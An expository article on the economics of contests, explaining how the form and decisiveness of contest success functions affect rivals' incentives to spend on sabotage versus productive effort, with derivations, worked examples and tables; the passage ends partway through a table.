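# How the form and decisiveness of a contest shape incentives to sabotage rivals

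## Contests, sabotage and the choice between them

A contest is a competition for a prize in which no competitor gets its spending back, win or lose. In an ordinary auction, by contrast, the losers keep their money. Elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, sport and patent races are all contests in this sense, and economists have since applied the same models to races between developers of artificial intelligence. The theory grew out of work by Gordon Tullock (1967, 1980) and Anne Krueger (1974) on rent-seeking, which is spending to capture an existing privilege, such as a monopoly licence, without producing anything new. According to Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a modeller has to specify the competitors, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a rule, called the contest success function, that turns everyone's actions into chances of winning.

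Two colleagues who want the same promotion can each work harder, but each can also withhold information that the other needs. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of sabotage, describes how this happened at Microsoft under Steve Ballmer. The company ranked employees against each other, rewarding those at the top with bonuses and threatening the jobs of those at the bottom, and some employees withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead in the rankings. Two firms racing for one patent face the same choice, since each can hire more researchers or obstruct the other's research. The economist William Baumol analysed this kind of obstruction in 1992.

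Productive effort, written x, is costly action that raises one's own performance, such as working late or hiring researchers. Sabotage, written s, is costly action that lowers a rival's performance, such as withholding information or disrupting a rival's laboratory. The usual reference for sabotage is *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989), and Chowdhury and Gürtler quote its definition: "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another".

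The definition is broader than the everyday word because it includes legal acts. For example, it covers the soup maker Progresso's advertising that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate. Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4 to 5 percent when those advertisements ran. The definition is also narrower than the everyday word, because it excludes cheating that only improves the cheater's own performance, such as an athlete taking a banned drug. Chowdhury and Gürtler include theft of a rival's secrets among their examples, but it fits the definition only to the extent that the victim performs worse as a result. A thief who merely copies a design has found an easier substitute for productive effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler also require a material motive, which separates sabotage from punishment and spite.

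### The payoff

Two rivals, i and j, choose their efforts simultaneously. Competitor i puts effort x_i into its own performance and s_i into sabotaging j, and j does the same against i. A competitor's effective effort, b, is what remains of its productive effort after the rival's sabotage. If nobody sabotages, effective effort equals productive effort.

Modellers differ on how the damage enters. Many subtract it, so that

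$$b_j = x_j - \theta s_i$$

where θ is the effectiveness of sabotage, the amount of the rival's output that one unit destroys. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, use this expression and the term "effective effort", although the saboteurs in their model work against their own side (residents who do not want their region to win an airport, for example). Others let sabotage cut the rival's output by a proportion, for instance

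$$b_j = \frac{x_j}{1 + \theta s_i}$$

and *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, a recent paper in the journal *Theory and Decision*, studies a two-player contest of this proportional kind. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, another survey, adds models in which sabotage raises the rival's cost of effort or makes the prize worth less to it.

The success function then gives i's chance of winning, p_i, from the two effective efforts. With V for the value of the prize, and c_x and c_s for the cost of one unit of productive effort and one unit of sabotage, competitor i's expected payoff is

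$$\pi_i = p_i(b_i, b_j)\,V - c_x x_i - c_s s_i$$

Contestant i's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus the costs of effort and sabotage. It pays both costs whether it wins or loses. Suppose the prize is 100, unit costs are 1, and a laboratory spends 20 on its own research and 5 on hampering its rival. If its chance of winning is one half, its expected payoff is 50 − 20 − 5 = 25. It ends up with 75 if it wins and −25 if it loses.

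V is the gap between winning and losing, so if the loser of a promotion contest keeps a salary, V is only the difference between the two salaries. c_s includes all the saboteur's costs of sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler count the effort of carrying it out, the cost of hiding it, and punishment if it is detected. Constant unit costs are a simplification, and Amegashie instead uses a single cost function that rises at an increasing rate with the sum of effort and sabotage.

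### Why damaging a rival can pay

Contests do not reward damage itself, so a saboteur must benefit indirectly. In a two-player contest that always has a winner, the players' chances of winning sum to one (p_i + p_j = 1), so i gains whatever chance j loses. If a unit of sabotage by i lowers j's chance from 50 to 48 percent, it raises i's chance from 50 to 52 percent, the same gain i could get by improving their own work enough to add two points to their chance. Chowdhury and Gürtler use the same argument to explain all sabotage in contests.

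Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they know of fixes the total probability of winning, so any chance a rival loses goes to the other contestants. They name patent races among the cases where the total need not be fixed. Suppose two laboratories each have a 40 percent chance of making a discovery first, with a 20 percent chance that neither makes it before the money runs out. Sabotage that cuts one laboratory's chance to 38 percent may add less than two points to the other's, because it also raises the chance that neither succeeds. The standard models therefore probably overstate the return to sabotage in research races that can end without a winner, by an amount that depends on how likely that outcome is.

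A larger field also weakens the link. With three or more competitors, sabotaging one helps all the others, including those who took no part in it.

### First-order conditions

How much should a competitor spend on each activity? It should add to an activity as long as the last unit brings in more than it costs, and cut back if the last unit brings in less. At the best level, the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. Economists call this requirement a first-order condition, and there is one for each activity:

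$$V\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = c_x \qquad\qquad V\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = c_s$$

The derivative ∂p_i/∂x_i is the rise in i's chance of winning from one more small unit of productive effort, with everything else held fixed, and ∂p_i/∂s_i is the same for sabotage. Multiplying either by V converts the rise into money. With V = 100 and c_x = 1, competitor i should add productive effort until one more unit would raise its chance of winning by only one percentage point. If sabotage costs twice as much per unit, say because of the legal risk, the last unit of sabotage must raise that chance by two points.

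It may happen that even the very first unit of sabotage is worth less than that. Competitor i then does best to leave sabotage alone, and the condition for s weakens to an inequality: at s_i = 0, the gain is no larger than the cost. So a model with the option of sabotage does not always predict sabotage. (A first-order condition can also hold at a point where the payoff is at its lowest, so one has to check that returns diminish around the solution. In some very decisive contests they do not.)

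The two conditions become more informative once effective effort is back in the picture. Productive effort raises i's chance by raising b_i, and sabotage raises it by lowering b_j:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_i}\cdot\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_j}\cdot\frac{\partial b_j}{\partial s_i}$$

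Both factors in the sabotage expression are negative, so their product is positive. Competitor i's chance of winning falls when the rival's effective effort rises, and the rival's effective effort falls when i sabotages. The success function determines how the chance of winning responds to b_i and b_j. How b_i and b_j respond to spending depends on whether sabotage subtracts from the rival's effort or scales it down.

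Each competitor's best choice depends on what the other does, so the conditions for both must hold at once. In a Nash equilibrium, no competitor gains by changing only its own spending. The equilibrium is in pure strategies if each competitor picks one level of x and one of s rather than choosing at random among several.

Sport gives a rough check on whether people respond to V and c_s as the conditions predict. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, whose work Chowdhury and Gürtler review, studied Spanish football after a win became worth three league points instead of two. Fouls increased, and teams fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders. They interpret the extra defenders as sabotage, which is a stretch because defending is part of playing well, but the fouls are stronger evidence. On the cost side, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter compared the judo world championships of 2007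 and 2009, before and after a rule change that let fighters commit one obstructive act without a penalty. Such acts became more common in the data set, which Amegashie reports as 1,422 fights. Both findings fit the theory, but they come from settings where a referee sees most of the damage, and neither separates the effect of the rule that picks the winner from the effect of the prize or the penalty.

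### Two starting points and two questions

Ronald Dye had raised the problem of sabotage in contests in 1984, but most of the literature builds on Lazear, who studied pay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, had shown that paying workers by rank gives risk-neutral workers (those who care only about the average outcome) the same efficient incentives as paying them for what they produce. Lazear added the possibility that workers might raise their rank by sabotaging others, which gives firms a reason to narrow the gap between winners' and losers' pay (a smaller V in the notation above). A model without sabotage has trouble explaining why a firm would want a narrower gap, since in that model a smaller prize only makes workers work less.

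Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, extended the idea to lobbying, where an interest group can promote its own project or undermine a particular competitor's, and found that sabotage occurs mainly in contests with few competitors. In lobbying, "productive" effort may be a waste for society, so the word means only that the effort helps the competitor who makes it.

Lazear's tournament model awards the prize to the best performance, where performance is effort plus luck. Konrad used the kind of success function that Tullock introduced, in which only the ratio of efforts matters. In a third family of models, the chance of winning depends on the difference between efforts. One question is therefore whether results on how sabotage compares with productive effort carry over from one family to the others.

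In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) examine contests without sabotage and show that Tullock's formula makes a strong assumption: whenever the leading competitor spends more, the trailing competitor's spending becomes less effective. They call this suppression. It seems right for a patent race with strong legal protection, but where knowledge leaks out quickly, the leader's research may make the follower's research more productive. Under their alternative formula, which allows for both cases, some familiar conclusions reverse. For example, uncertainty about rivals' costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it in the opposite case. Since these conclusions depend on the choice of formula, there is some reason to worry that conclusions about sabotage do too.

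Decisiveness is how strongly a given lead in effective effort raises the chance of winning. In the least decisive contests, effort has no influence on who wins. In the most decisive, the all-pay auction, the contestant with the higher effective effort is certain to win, and losers do not get their effort back. Each family of success functions has its own parameter for decisiveness: an exponent r where the ratio of effective efforts matters, a coefficient k where the gap matters, and the spread of luck σ where the best performance wins. A smaller σ makes the contest more decisive.

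A more decisive contest can encourage more sabotage without shifting the mix of spending toward it. *Sabotage* (2024), a chapter of the Cambridge University Press textbook *Contests: Theory and Applications*, warns that contests highly responsive to effort may create a significant incentive for sabotage, so an organiser who wants the best competitor to win has to accept more of it. But a sharper rule makes a lead worth more whether a competitor gains it by improving its own work or by spoiling someone else's. If decisiveness raises ∂p_i/∂b_i and the size of ∂p_i/∂b_j in the same proportion, the return to both activities rises and competitors have no direct reason to shift spending from one to the other. The mix tilts only if decisiveness raises one of these effects proportionally more than the other, or if the two activities run into diminishing returns at different speeds.

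## The three families of contest success function

### Ratios of effort

Tullock's rule shares out the chances of winning in proportion to effort, after raising each effort to a power r. Where competitors can sabotage each other, effective effort b goes into the formula in place of productive effort:

$$p_i = \frac{b_i^{\,r}}{b_i^{\,r} + b_j^{\,r}}$$

If both efforts are zero, each side wins with probability one half by convention. The odds, p_i/p_j, equal (b_i/b_j)^r. Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so economists call this the ratio form. The exponent r is its decisiveness, and a 1 percent rise in the ratio of efforts raises the odds by about r percent. Suppose the stronger competitor's effective effort is 120 and the weaker's is 100. At r = 1 the odds are 1.2 to 1, and the stronger competitor wins with probability 0.545. At r = 4 the odds are 1.2⁴, or about 2.07 to 1, and the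 probability is 0.675. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

The ratio form belongs to a wider class that Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, a survey of success functions, call additive:

$$p_i = \frac{f(b_i)}{f(b_i) + f(b_j)}$$

Here f is any increasing function, and the ratio form is the case f(b) = b^r. Modellers can put a weight in front of each f to represent a biased judge or a natural advantage. They can also add a constant s to the denominator to allow for the chance that nobody wins. With f(b) = b, efforts of 100 each and s = 50 give each of the two laboratories a 40 percent chance, as in the earlier case. If j's effective effort then drops to 95, j loses 1.2 percentage points and i gains only 0.8.

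### Gaps in effort

Choosing f(b) = e^{kb} gives a formula in which the gap between efforts matters and their ratio does not:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{k b_i}}{e^{k b_i} + e^{k b_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(b_i - b_j)}}$$

In the logistic difference form, each extra unit of lead in effort multiplies the odds of winning by e^k, so at k = 0.02 one more unit raises them by about 2 percent. A lead of 20 gives odds of e^{0.4}, about 1.49 to 1, and a probability of winning of 0.599. Decisiveness here is k, a rate per unit of effort, whereas the ratio form's exponent r is a pure number.

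A simpler version makes the chance of winning a straight line in the gap:

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + k\,(b_i - b_j), \quad \text{with 0 and 1 as limits}$$

Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, used this formula because existing models of rent-seeking covered only outcomes that were either infinitely sensitive to effort or fairly insensitive to it, and they wanted to solve the cases in between. In the linear version, k is the slope of the win probability, while the logistic curve has a slope of k/4 at a tie, so a linear k of 0.005 matches a logistic k of 0.02 when efforts are close. In the linear version with k = 0.005, a lead of 20 gives a win probability of 0.6 and a lead of 100 makes victory certain, whereas no lead guarantees victory in the logistic version.

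### Effort plus luck

Lazear and Rosen's tournament starts from performance, y_i = b_i + ε_i, where ε_i is luck. Competitor i wins when its lead in effort outweighs the rival's advantage in luck, that is, when ε_j − ε_i is smaller than b_i − b_j. So

$$p_i = G(b_i - b_j)$$

where G(z) is the probability that the net luck ε_j − ε_i falls below z. If each competitor's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, net luck has standard deviation σ√2, and G is the familiar S-shaped normal curve. What counts is the size of the lead measured against σ√2, so halving the spread of luck has the same effect on p as doubling the lead. With σ = 64, a lead of 20 is about 0.22 standard deviations of net luck and gives a probability of 0.587.

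The normal version has no simple closed formula, which Jia and his co-authors suspect is why contest theorists have used it less than Tullock's. But almost all models of sabotage in contests use the Lazear and Rosen tournament, as Amegashie notes. Most theoretical results on sabotage therefore come from one family.

### How the families connect

Luck that adds to effort always produces a function of the gap, because the two efforts enter only through b_i − b_j. The distribution of luck determines which of the formulas above results. If net luck is uniform between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k), G is a straight line and the result is the linear form. If each competitor's luck follows the extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve used for the largest of many draws), the result is exactly the logistic form. In that case σ, the standard deviation of each competitor's luck, is π/(k√6), or about 1.28/k.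 With k = 0.02, σ is about 64, the value used in the normal example.

The ratio form results if luck multiplies effort. Let performance be y_i = b_i ε_i, and let ε_i follow the exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Each performance is then exponential too, with mean b_i, and the probability that i's is the larger is

$$\Pr(y_i > y_j) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{b_j}\,e^{-y/b_j}\,e^{-y/b_i}\,dy = \frac{1/b_j}{1/b_i + 1/b_j} = \frac{b_i}{b_i + b_j}$$

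The integral runs over every level y that the rival might reach, multiplying the likelihood of y by the chance that i exceeds it. Jia and his co-authors credit this derivation, for r = 1, to Hirshleifer and Riley (1992). The derivation extends to other values of r if the r-th power of luck is exponentially distributed, because raising both performances to the power r doesn't change which is larger.

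Exponential luck works for two competitors but fails for three. Take efforts of 2, 1 and 1. The ratio form with r = 1 gives the strongest competitor a probability of 2/4 = 0.5, whereas exponential luck gives 0.533. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, found the distribution that works for any number, the inverse exponential, for which

$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le z) = e^{-\alpha z^{-r}}$$

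with α a positive constant. (At r = 1 it is the distribution of one divided by an exponential variable.) The probability that competitor j performs below y is then exp(−α b_j^r y^{−r}). Multiplying such terms together for all competitors adds up their b^r, so the probability that i comes out on top is

$$p_i = \int_0^\infty \alpha r\, b_i^{\,r}\, y^{-r-1}\, e^{-\alpha y^{-r}\sum_j b_j^{\,r}}\,dy = \frac{b_i^{\,r}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,r}}$$

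With more than two competitors whose luck is independent, no other distribution yields the ratio form. *Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007) shows a similar equivalence between ranking competitors by noisy output and ratio-form contests when several competitors win prizes.

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so ln y_i = ln b_i + ln ε_i. The logarithm of inverse exponential luck follows the extreme value distribution, the same one that gave the logistic form. The ratio form is therefore a logistic difference form in the logarithms of effort:

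$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r(\ln b_i - \ln b_j)}} = \frac{b_i^{\,r}}{b_i^{\,r} + b_j^{\,r}}$$

All the formulas so far have the form p_i = G(f(b_i) − f(b_j)), where G describes luck and f describes how effort turns into performance. Setting f(b) = b gives the difference forms, and f(b) = ln b gives the ratio form. Klunover (2020) uses the general form in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, a study of sabotage in promotion ladders.

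The template also shows how noisy Tullock's standard case is. The logarithm of luck has a standard deviation of about 1.28/r, so one standard deviation of good luck multiplies a competitor's performance by about 3.6 at r = 1 and by about 1.4 at r = 4. Jia and his co-authors state that inverse exponential luck has neither a mean nor a variance. In fact, the mean is infinite only when r is 1 or less and the variance only when r is 2 or less, though very large strokes of luck are common enough to matter even when both are finite.

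There is a reasonable argument that luck of that kind is realistic for research. Suppose each firm pays for a number of independent experiments, all drawing on the same pool of possible ideas, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm with 120 experiments against 100 wins with probability 120/220, which is the ratio form with r = 1. Jia and his co-authors attribute the general result to Baye and Hoppe (2003), who built on Fullerton and McAfee (1999). Baye and Hoppe also showed that a race to be first becomes a ratio-form contest when firms barely discount the future. If a firm learns from its earlier experiments, or if rivals draw on different pools of ideas, a firm's share of the experiments no longer equals its chance of winning.

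The randomness can also come from the judge. In a model by Corchón and Dahm (2010) that the same survey describes, an official weighs i's case, f(b_i), by 1 − t and j's case, f(b_j), by t, and picks whichever scores higher. The official knows t, but the competitors know only that it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Competitor i wins if (1 − t)f(b_i) exceeds t f(b_j), which means t must be below f(b_i)/(f(b_i) + f(b_j)). This ratio is therefore i's probability of winning, so the model produces the additive form even though the competitors' performance is not random.

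### Rescaling and shifting

Under the ratio form, the probabilities of winning stay the same if both competitors double their effective effort, a property economists call scale invariance. The difference form is translation invariant, meaning the probabilities stay the same if both competitors add the same amount of effective effort. The table shows the stronger competitor's chance of winning when efforts of 100 and 120 both double, and when both rise by 100.

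| Success function | 120 against 100 | 240 against 200 | 220 against 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, r = 1 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.524 |
| Ratio, r = 4 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.594 |
| Logistic, k = 0.02 | 0.599 | 0.690 | 0.599 |
| Linear, k = 0.005 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Normal luck, σ = 64 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.587 |

The logistic, linear and normal functions in the bottom three rows are nearly the same over gaps of this size, so the choice among them matters much less than whether the function uses ratios or gaps.

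Corchón objects to difference forms because their probabilities depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or cents. I don't find that objection strong as stated, since k is a rate per unit of spending and anyone who switches from dollars to cents can divide k by 100.

When two competitors both double their spending, the effect on their odds depends on how noise enters the contest. Noise that multiplies effort grows in proportion to spending and leaves the odds unchanged, whereas additive noise stays the same size, so a competitor with the same percentage lead becomes more likely to win. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, observe that additive noise may be as plausible as the more usual multiplicative noise, depending on the application.

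Real contests may well fall between the ratio and logistic forms. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises all the functions that satisfy a weighted mixture of the two invariances, with both forms as special cases.

### Skaperdas's axioms

Another way to justify a formula is to list properties that any reasonable contest should have and work out which formulas satisfy them all. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for the additive class. In Corchón's statement of the result there are five properties:

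- Anyone who makes some effort has some chance of winning.
- A competitor's chance rises with its own effort and falls with anyone else's.
- Only efforts matter, and names do not. If two competitors swap efforts, they swap chances.
- If some competitors stay out, their efforts have no influence on the contest among the rest.
- When a competitor stays out, the others' chances grow in proportion, so the odds between any two of them stay the same.

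These properties together are equivalent to the additive form with some increasing f. Adding scale invariance implies f(b) = b^r, and adding translation invariance instead implies f(b) = e^{kb}.

The last property on the list is the most doubtful. Corchón gives a counterexample from a football league in which three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 takes four points from its matches with Team 2, which takes one, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Half the time, Team 3 beats Team 1 twice, and Team 2 wins the league with seven points. The other half, Team 1 beats Team 3 twice and wins the league with ten. Teams 1 and 2 are so equally likely to become champions, but without Team 3, Team 1 would win every time.

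With only two rivals, the axioms do not single out Tullock's formula. The properties about competitors staying out impose no restriction, and scale invariance alone allows many functions of the ratio b_j/b_i. One, from Alcalde and Dahm (2007), gives the stronger competitor, i, a winning probability of 1 − ½(b_j/b_i)^a, where a is a positive constant. Corchón presents it as a way around the problem of units. At a = 1, this probability is 0.583 for 120 against 100, and it is the same when both double. A model of two rivals that uses Tullock's formula therefore needs another justification, such as the multiplicative luck described above.

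### Hirshleifer's case for the difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, introduced the logistic form to contest theory because he thought the ratio form gave wrong answers about conflict. His main complaint was that, under the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything if its opponent commits any resources at all. Under the logistic form, that side keeps a chance of 1/(1 + e^{kb_j}), which is 0.12 if k = 0.02 and the opponent commits 100. The forms differ because luck multiplies effort in the ratio form, so zero effort stays at zero, whereas luck is added to effort in the logistic form, so a side that spends nothing can beat a modest effort with good luck. Hirshleifer's own reason was that a victor has to find and extract the spoils, which takes resources even when nobody resists, so a country that surrenders can expect to keep part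 of what it had.

Peace therefore cannot be an equilibrium under the ratio form. If neither side spends anything, each has a half share, and either could take the whole prize by spending a penny. Under the logistic form, the first unit of effort raises a side's share by only k/4, so with a unit cost of 1, neither side gains by arming as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/k. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is 100, exactly at that limit, and both sides spend nothing and expect 50 each.

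One side can also surrender while the other fights. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, again with k = 0.04, the first side spends 65.8 and the second spends nothing. The first wins with probability 0.933 and has an expected payoff of 307. The second does better by keeping its 6.7 percent chance of winning than by fighting. This could never be stable under the ratio form, because a side whose opponent spends nothing wins for certain with any positive spending, so it would always want to spend less.

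Hirshleifer also argued that in battle, the largest gain from extra effort comes from moving from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. The logistic curve fits this argument because it is steepest at equal efforts. The ratio form has diminishing returns throughout when r is 1 or less. When r is above 1, it is steepest before parity, at a win probability of p = (r − 1)/(2r). At r = 4, this probability is 0.375, which a competitor reaches with 88 percent of the rival's effort.

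Hirshleifer had little evidence for this. He cited T. N. Dupuy's curves for combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the steepest point lay slightly away from equal forces. Dupuy attributed this to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit. Hirshleifer still expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an undifferentiated battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness, and the difference form to fit where there are refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. The argument about surrender seems the most persuasive part of his case, and it applies to any contest in which a competitor that stops spending keeps something.

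### Marginal returns to effective effort

How much is one more unit of effective effort worth? For the ratio and logistic forms the easiest route is through the logarithm of the odds, because it is so simple in both:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = r(\ln b_i - \ln b_j) \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = k(b_i - b_j)$$

A small change in p changes the left-hand side by that change divided by p(1 − p). Differentiating both sides with respect to b_i and rearranging gives the marginal return for the ratio form and for the logistic form:

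$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_i} = \frac{r\,p_i(1-p_i)}{b_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_i} = k\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks as the result becomes a foregone conclusion. The ratio form also divides by b_i, so the same unit is worth less to a competitor that already has a lot. For the noise-based form the marginal return is the density of net luck at the current gap:

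$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_i} = g(b_i - b_j)$$

where g is the slope of G. An extra unit of effort changes the result only if the two performances would otherwise have been almost level, and g measures how likely that is. In the linear form the density is flat, so the return is k at every gap inside the limits.

In Klunover's worked example, performance equals the square root of effort, plus luck distributed uniformly between −5 and 5, and the prize is 20. The density of net luck at a tie is 1/10, and the slope of the square root at effort b is 1/(2√b). With a unit cost of 1 and no sabotage, the first-order condition is 20 × (1/10) × 1/(2√b) = 1, so each of two equal competitors chooses an effort of 1. For the ratio form, the condition at a tie is Vr/(4b) = c_x, so b = rV/(4c_x), which is 25 for a prize of 100, a unit cost of 1 and r = 1.

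The returns to lowering the rival's effective effort follow from the same log odds. For the ratio form, the gain from taking one unit off b_j is r p_i(1 − p_i)/b_j. For the logistic and noise-based forms it equals the gain from adding a unit to b_i. Hirshleifer called this equality possibly surprising, because it holds at every pair of efforts, however lopsided. With efforts of 120 and 100, the returns in percentage points per unit are:

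| Success function | Stronger side adds a unit | Stronger side's rival loses a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, r = 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Ratio, r = 4 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Logistic, k = 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Normal luck, σ = 64 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Under the ratio form, raising r from 1 to 4 makes both returns about 3.5 times as large but leaves the ratio between them at b_i/b_j = 1.2. Which return is larger therefore depends on who is ahead and not on decisiveness. The leader gains more from taking a unit off the rival than from adding one of its own, and the reverse is true for the trailing side.

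Making a contest more decisive raises returns when the gap is small and lowers them when it is large. Halving σ from 64 to 32 raises the return at a gap of 20 from 0.43 to 0.80 points per unit. At a gap of 200, the same change cuts the return from 0.04 points to almost nothing, because luck is very unlikely to close the gap.

### Suppression, empowerment and the cubic form

Suppression, the weakening of the trailing side's effort when the leader spends more, follows directly from the ratio form. With r = 1, the weaker side's return to effort is b_i/(b_i + b_j)². With 120 against 100 that is 0.248 points per unit, and if the leader goes up to 140 it falls to 0.243. Sorokin and Matros prove that the same holds for every value of r by differentiating the success function once with respect to each effort:

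$$\frac{\partial^2 p_i}{\partial b_i\,\partial b_j} = \frac{r^2\, b_i^{\,r-1} b_j^{\,r-1}\,(b_i^{\,r} - b_j^{\,r})}{(b_i^{\,r} + b_j^{\,r})^3}$$

This cross-derivative is positive exactly when i leads. Since j's return to effort is −∂p_i/∂b_j, a positive value means that more effort by the leader lowers j's return. No choice of r reverses the sign, so the ratio form always implies this suppression.

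Difference forms only partly avoid this effect. Their cross-derivative is −g′(b_i − b_j), and for logistic or normal luck the density g falls as the gap widens, so a leader's effort again reduces the marginal effect of the other side's effort. The linear form has a flat density, so it has no cross-effect. Sorokin and Matros show that no difference form can produce the opposite effect, which they call empowerment, at every gap.

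Their alternative is a cubic polynomial:

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2} + (b_i - b_j)\left[A - B(b_i + b_j) + C\,b_i b_j\right]$$

A sets the return to the first units of effort, B sets how quickly a competitor's returns diminish, and C sets how competitors' efforts interact. The cross-derivative is 2C(b_i − b_j), so a positive C gives suppression and a negative C gives empowerment. A cubic is the lowest-degree polynomial that can produce either effect, because any symmetric polynomial of degree two or less has a cross-derivative of zero.

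Take A = B = 1 and efforts of 0.4 and 0.3, and let the leader move up to 0.5. With C = 1 the weaker side's return falls from 0.48 to 0.45. With C = −1 it rises from 0.32 to 0.35. The second case corresponds to a research race in which knowledge leaks out quickly. (The introduction to the paper claims that the mirror question, how the follower's effort affects the leader's return, has the same answer. By the paper's own cross-derivative it has the opposite sign.)

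In the cubic model, equilibrium effort and total spending rise with the degree of suppression, C, up to a moderate level and then fall. Past the peak, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, so competitors have to randomise.

If efforts are far enough apart, the cubic polynomial goes above 1 or below 0, and Sorokin and Matros have to cut it off at those limits. At very uneven efforts, it can imply that working harder lowers a competitor's own chance of winning. Their model also treats C as a fixed feature of the environment and has a single round of simultaneous choices, so it cannot describe a race in which knowledge leaks slowly at first and faster later. The formula is most useful for efforts that are fairly close together, where it is a good test of whether a result about contests depends on suppression.

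## When sabotage subtracts from a rival's output

Comparing the marginal returns to effective effort shows whether a competitor gains more by adding a unit to its own effective effort or by taking one off its rival's. Equilibrium also links competitor i's sabotage, s_i, to competitor j's productive effort, x_j. When sabotage is additive, so that j's effective effort is b_j = x_j − θs_i, this link is a short rule that does not include the success function.

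### The rival-cost condition

The cost per unit can vary with the amount of effort or sabotage. Let c_x(x) be the total cost of productive effort and c_s(s) the total cost of sabotage. Their slopes, c_x′(x) and c_s′(s), are the marginal costs, or the cost of the last unit. When unit costs are constant, these slopes equal c_x and c_s in the earlier formulas.

One unit of sabotage by i lowers j's effective effort by θ, so i adds sabotage until

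$$-\theta V\,\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_j} = c_s'(s_i)$$

Competitor j, for its part, adds productive effort until

$$V\,\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial b_j} = c_x'(x_j)$$

Both equations are about the same quantity, b_j. Since p_i + p_j = 1, any change in b_j moves the two chances of winning by equal and opposite amounts:

$$-\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial b_j}$$

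The left-hand side of i's condition is therefore θ times the left-hand side of j's, which j has already set equal to c_x′(x_j). Substituting gives

$$c_s'(s_i) = \theta\, c_x'(x_j)$$

Under the rival-cost condition, competitor i sabotages until the last unit costs as much as j would pay, at the margin, to repair the damage. If a unit of effort costs a rival laboratory 1 and a unit of sabotage destroys two units of that effort, the saboteur stops when its last unit costs 2. The condition holds because i gains exactly the chance of winning that j loses, and j's own spending shows what that chance is worth.

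Klunover (2020) derives the case in which θ is 1 and effort has a unit cost of 1, so that c_s′(s) = 1. He credits Konrad's 2009 textbook with the observation that sabotage then does not depend on the prize. The derivation here extends his result to any cost functions, and the same steps work for any kind of damage. If effective effort is b_j = h(x_j, s_i), where h rises with x_j and falls with s_i, they give

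$$c_s'(s_i) = c_x'(x_j)\cdot\frac{-\partial h/\partial s_i}{\partial h/\partial x_j}$$

The fraction is the extra effort j needs to offset one more unit of sabotage. It equals θ at every level of effort when sabotage is additive, but grows with j's effort when sabotage is multiplicative.

The condition assumes that both competitors value the prize equally and that one of them wins it. If i's prize is V_i and j's is V_j, the right-hand side is multiplied by V_i/V_j, so a competitor with more to gain sabotages more. The possibility that nobody wins reduces sabotage. In the earlier example of two laboratories that might both fail, j lost 1.2 percentage points and i gained only 0.8, so i would stop when the last unit of sabotage cost two-thirds of what the damage costs j. The condition also applies only to two competitors, because with more than two, part of the gain from sabotage goes to the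 other competitors.

Neither V nor any measure of decisiveness appears in the rival-cost condition. They can still affect sabotage indirectly by changing x_j, and therefore the marginal cost of the rival's effort. Whether they do depends on the shape of the cost functions.

### Constant cost of effort

If productive effort has a constant marginal cost c_x, the rival's marginal cost of repairing damage is also constant, and the condition becomes c_s′(s) = θc_x. Neither the size of the prize nor the decisiveness of the contest appears in this condition, so neither affects the level of sabotage, provided that an equilibrium with sabotage exists.

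In Klunover's example, the prize V is 80, effort costs c_x = 1 per unit, θ is 1 and sabotage costs s³/12. The marginal cost of sabotage, s²/4, equals that of effort at s = 2. Under the ratio form, two equal competitors each choose an effective effort of rV/(4c_x), the same as without sabotage, and add 2 units of productive effort to offset the damage.

| Decisiveness r | Sabotage | Productive effort | Effective effort | Sabotage as share of spending | Expected payoff |
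|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 5.3% | 27.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 22 | 20 | 2.9% | 17.3 |
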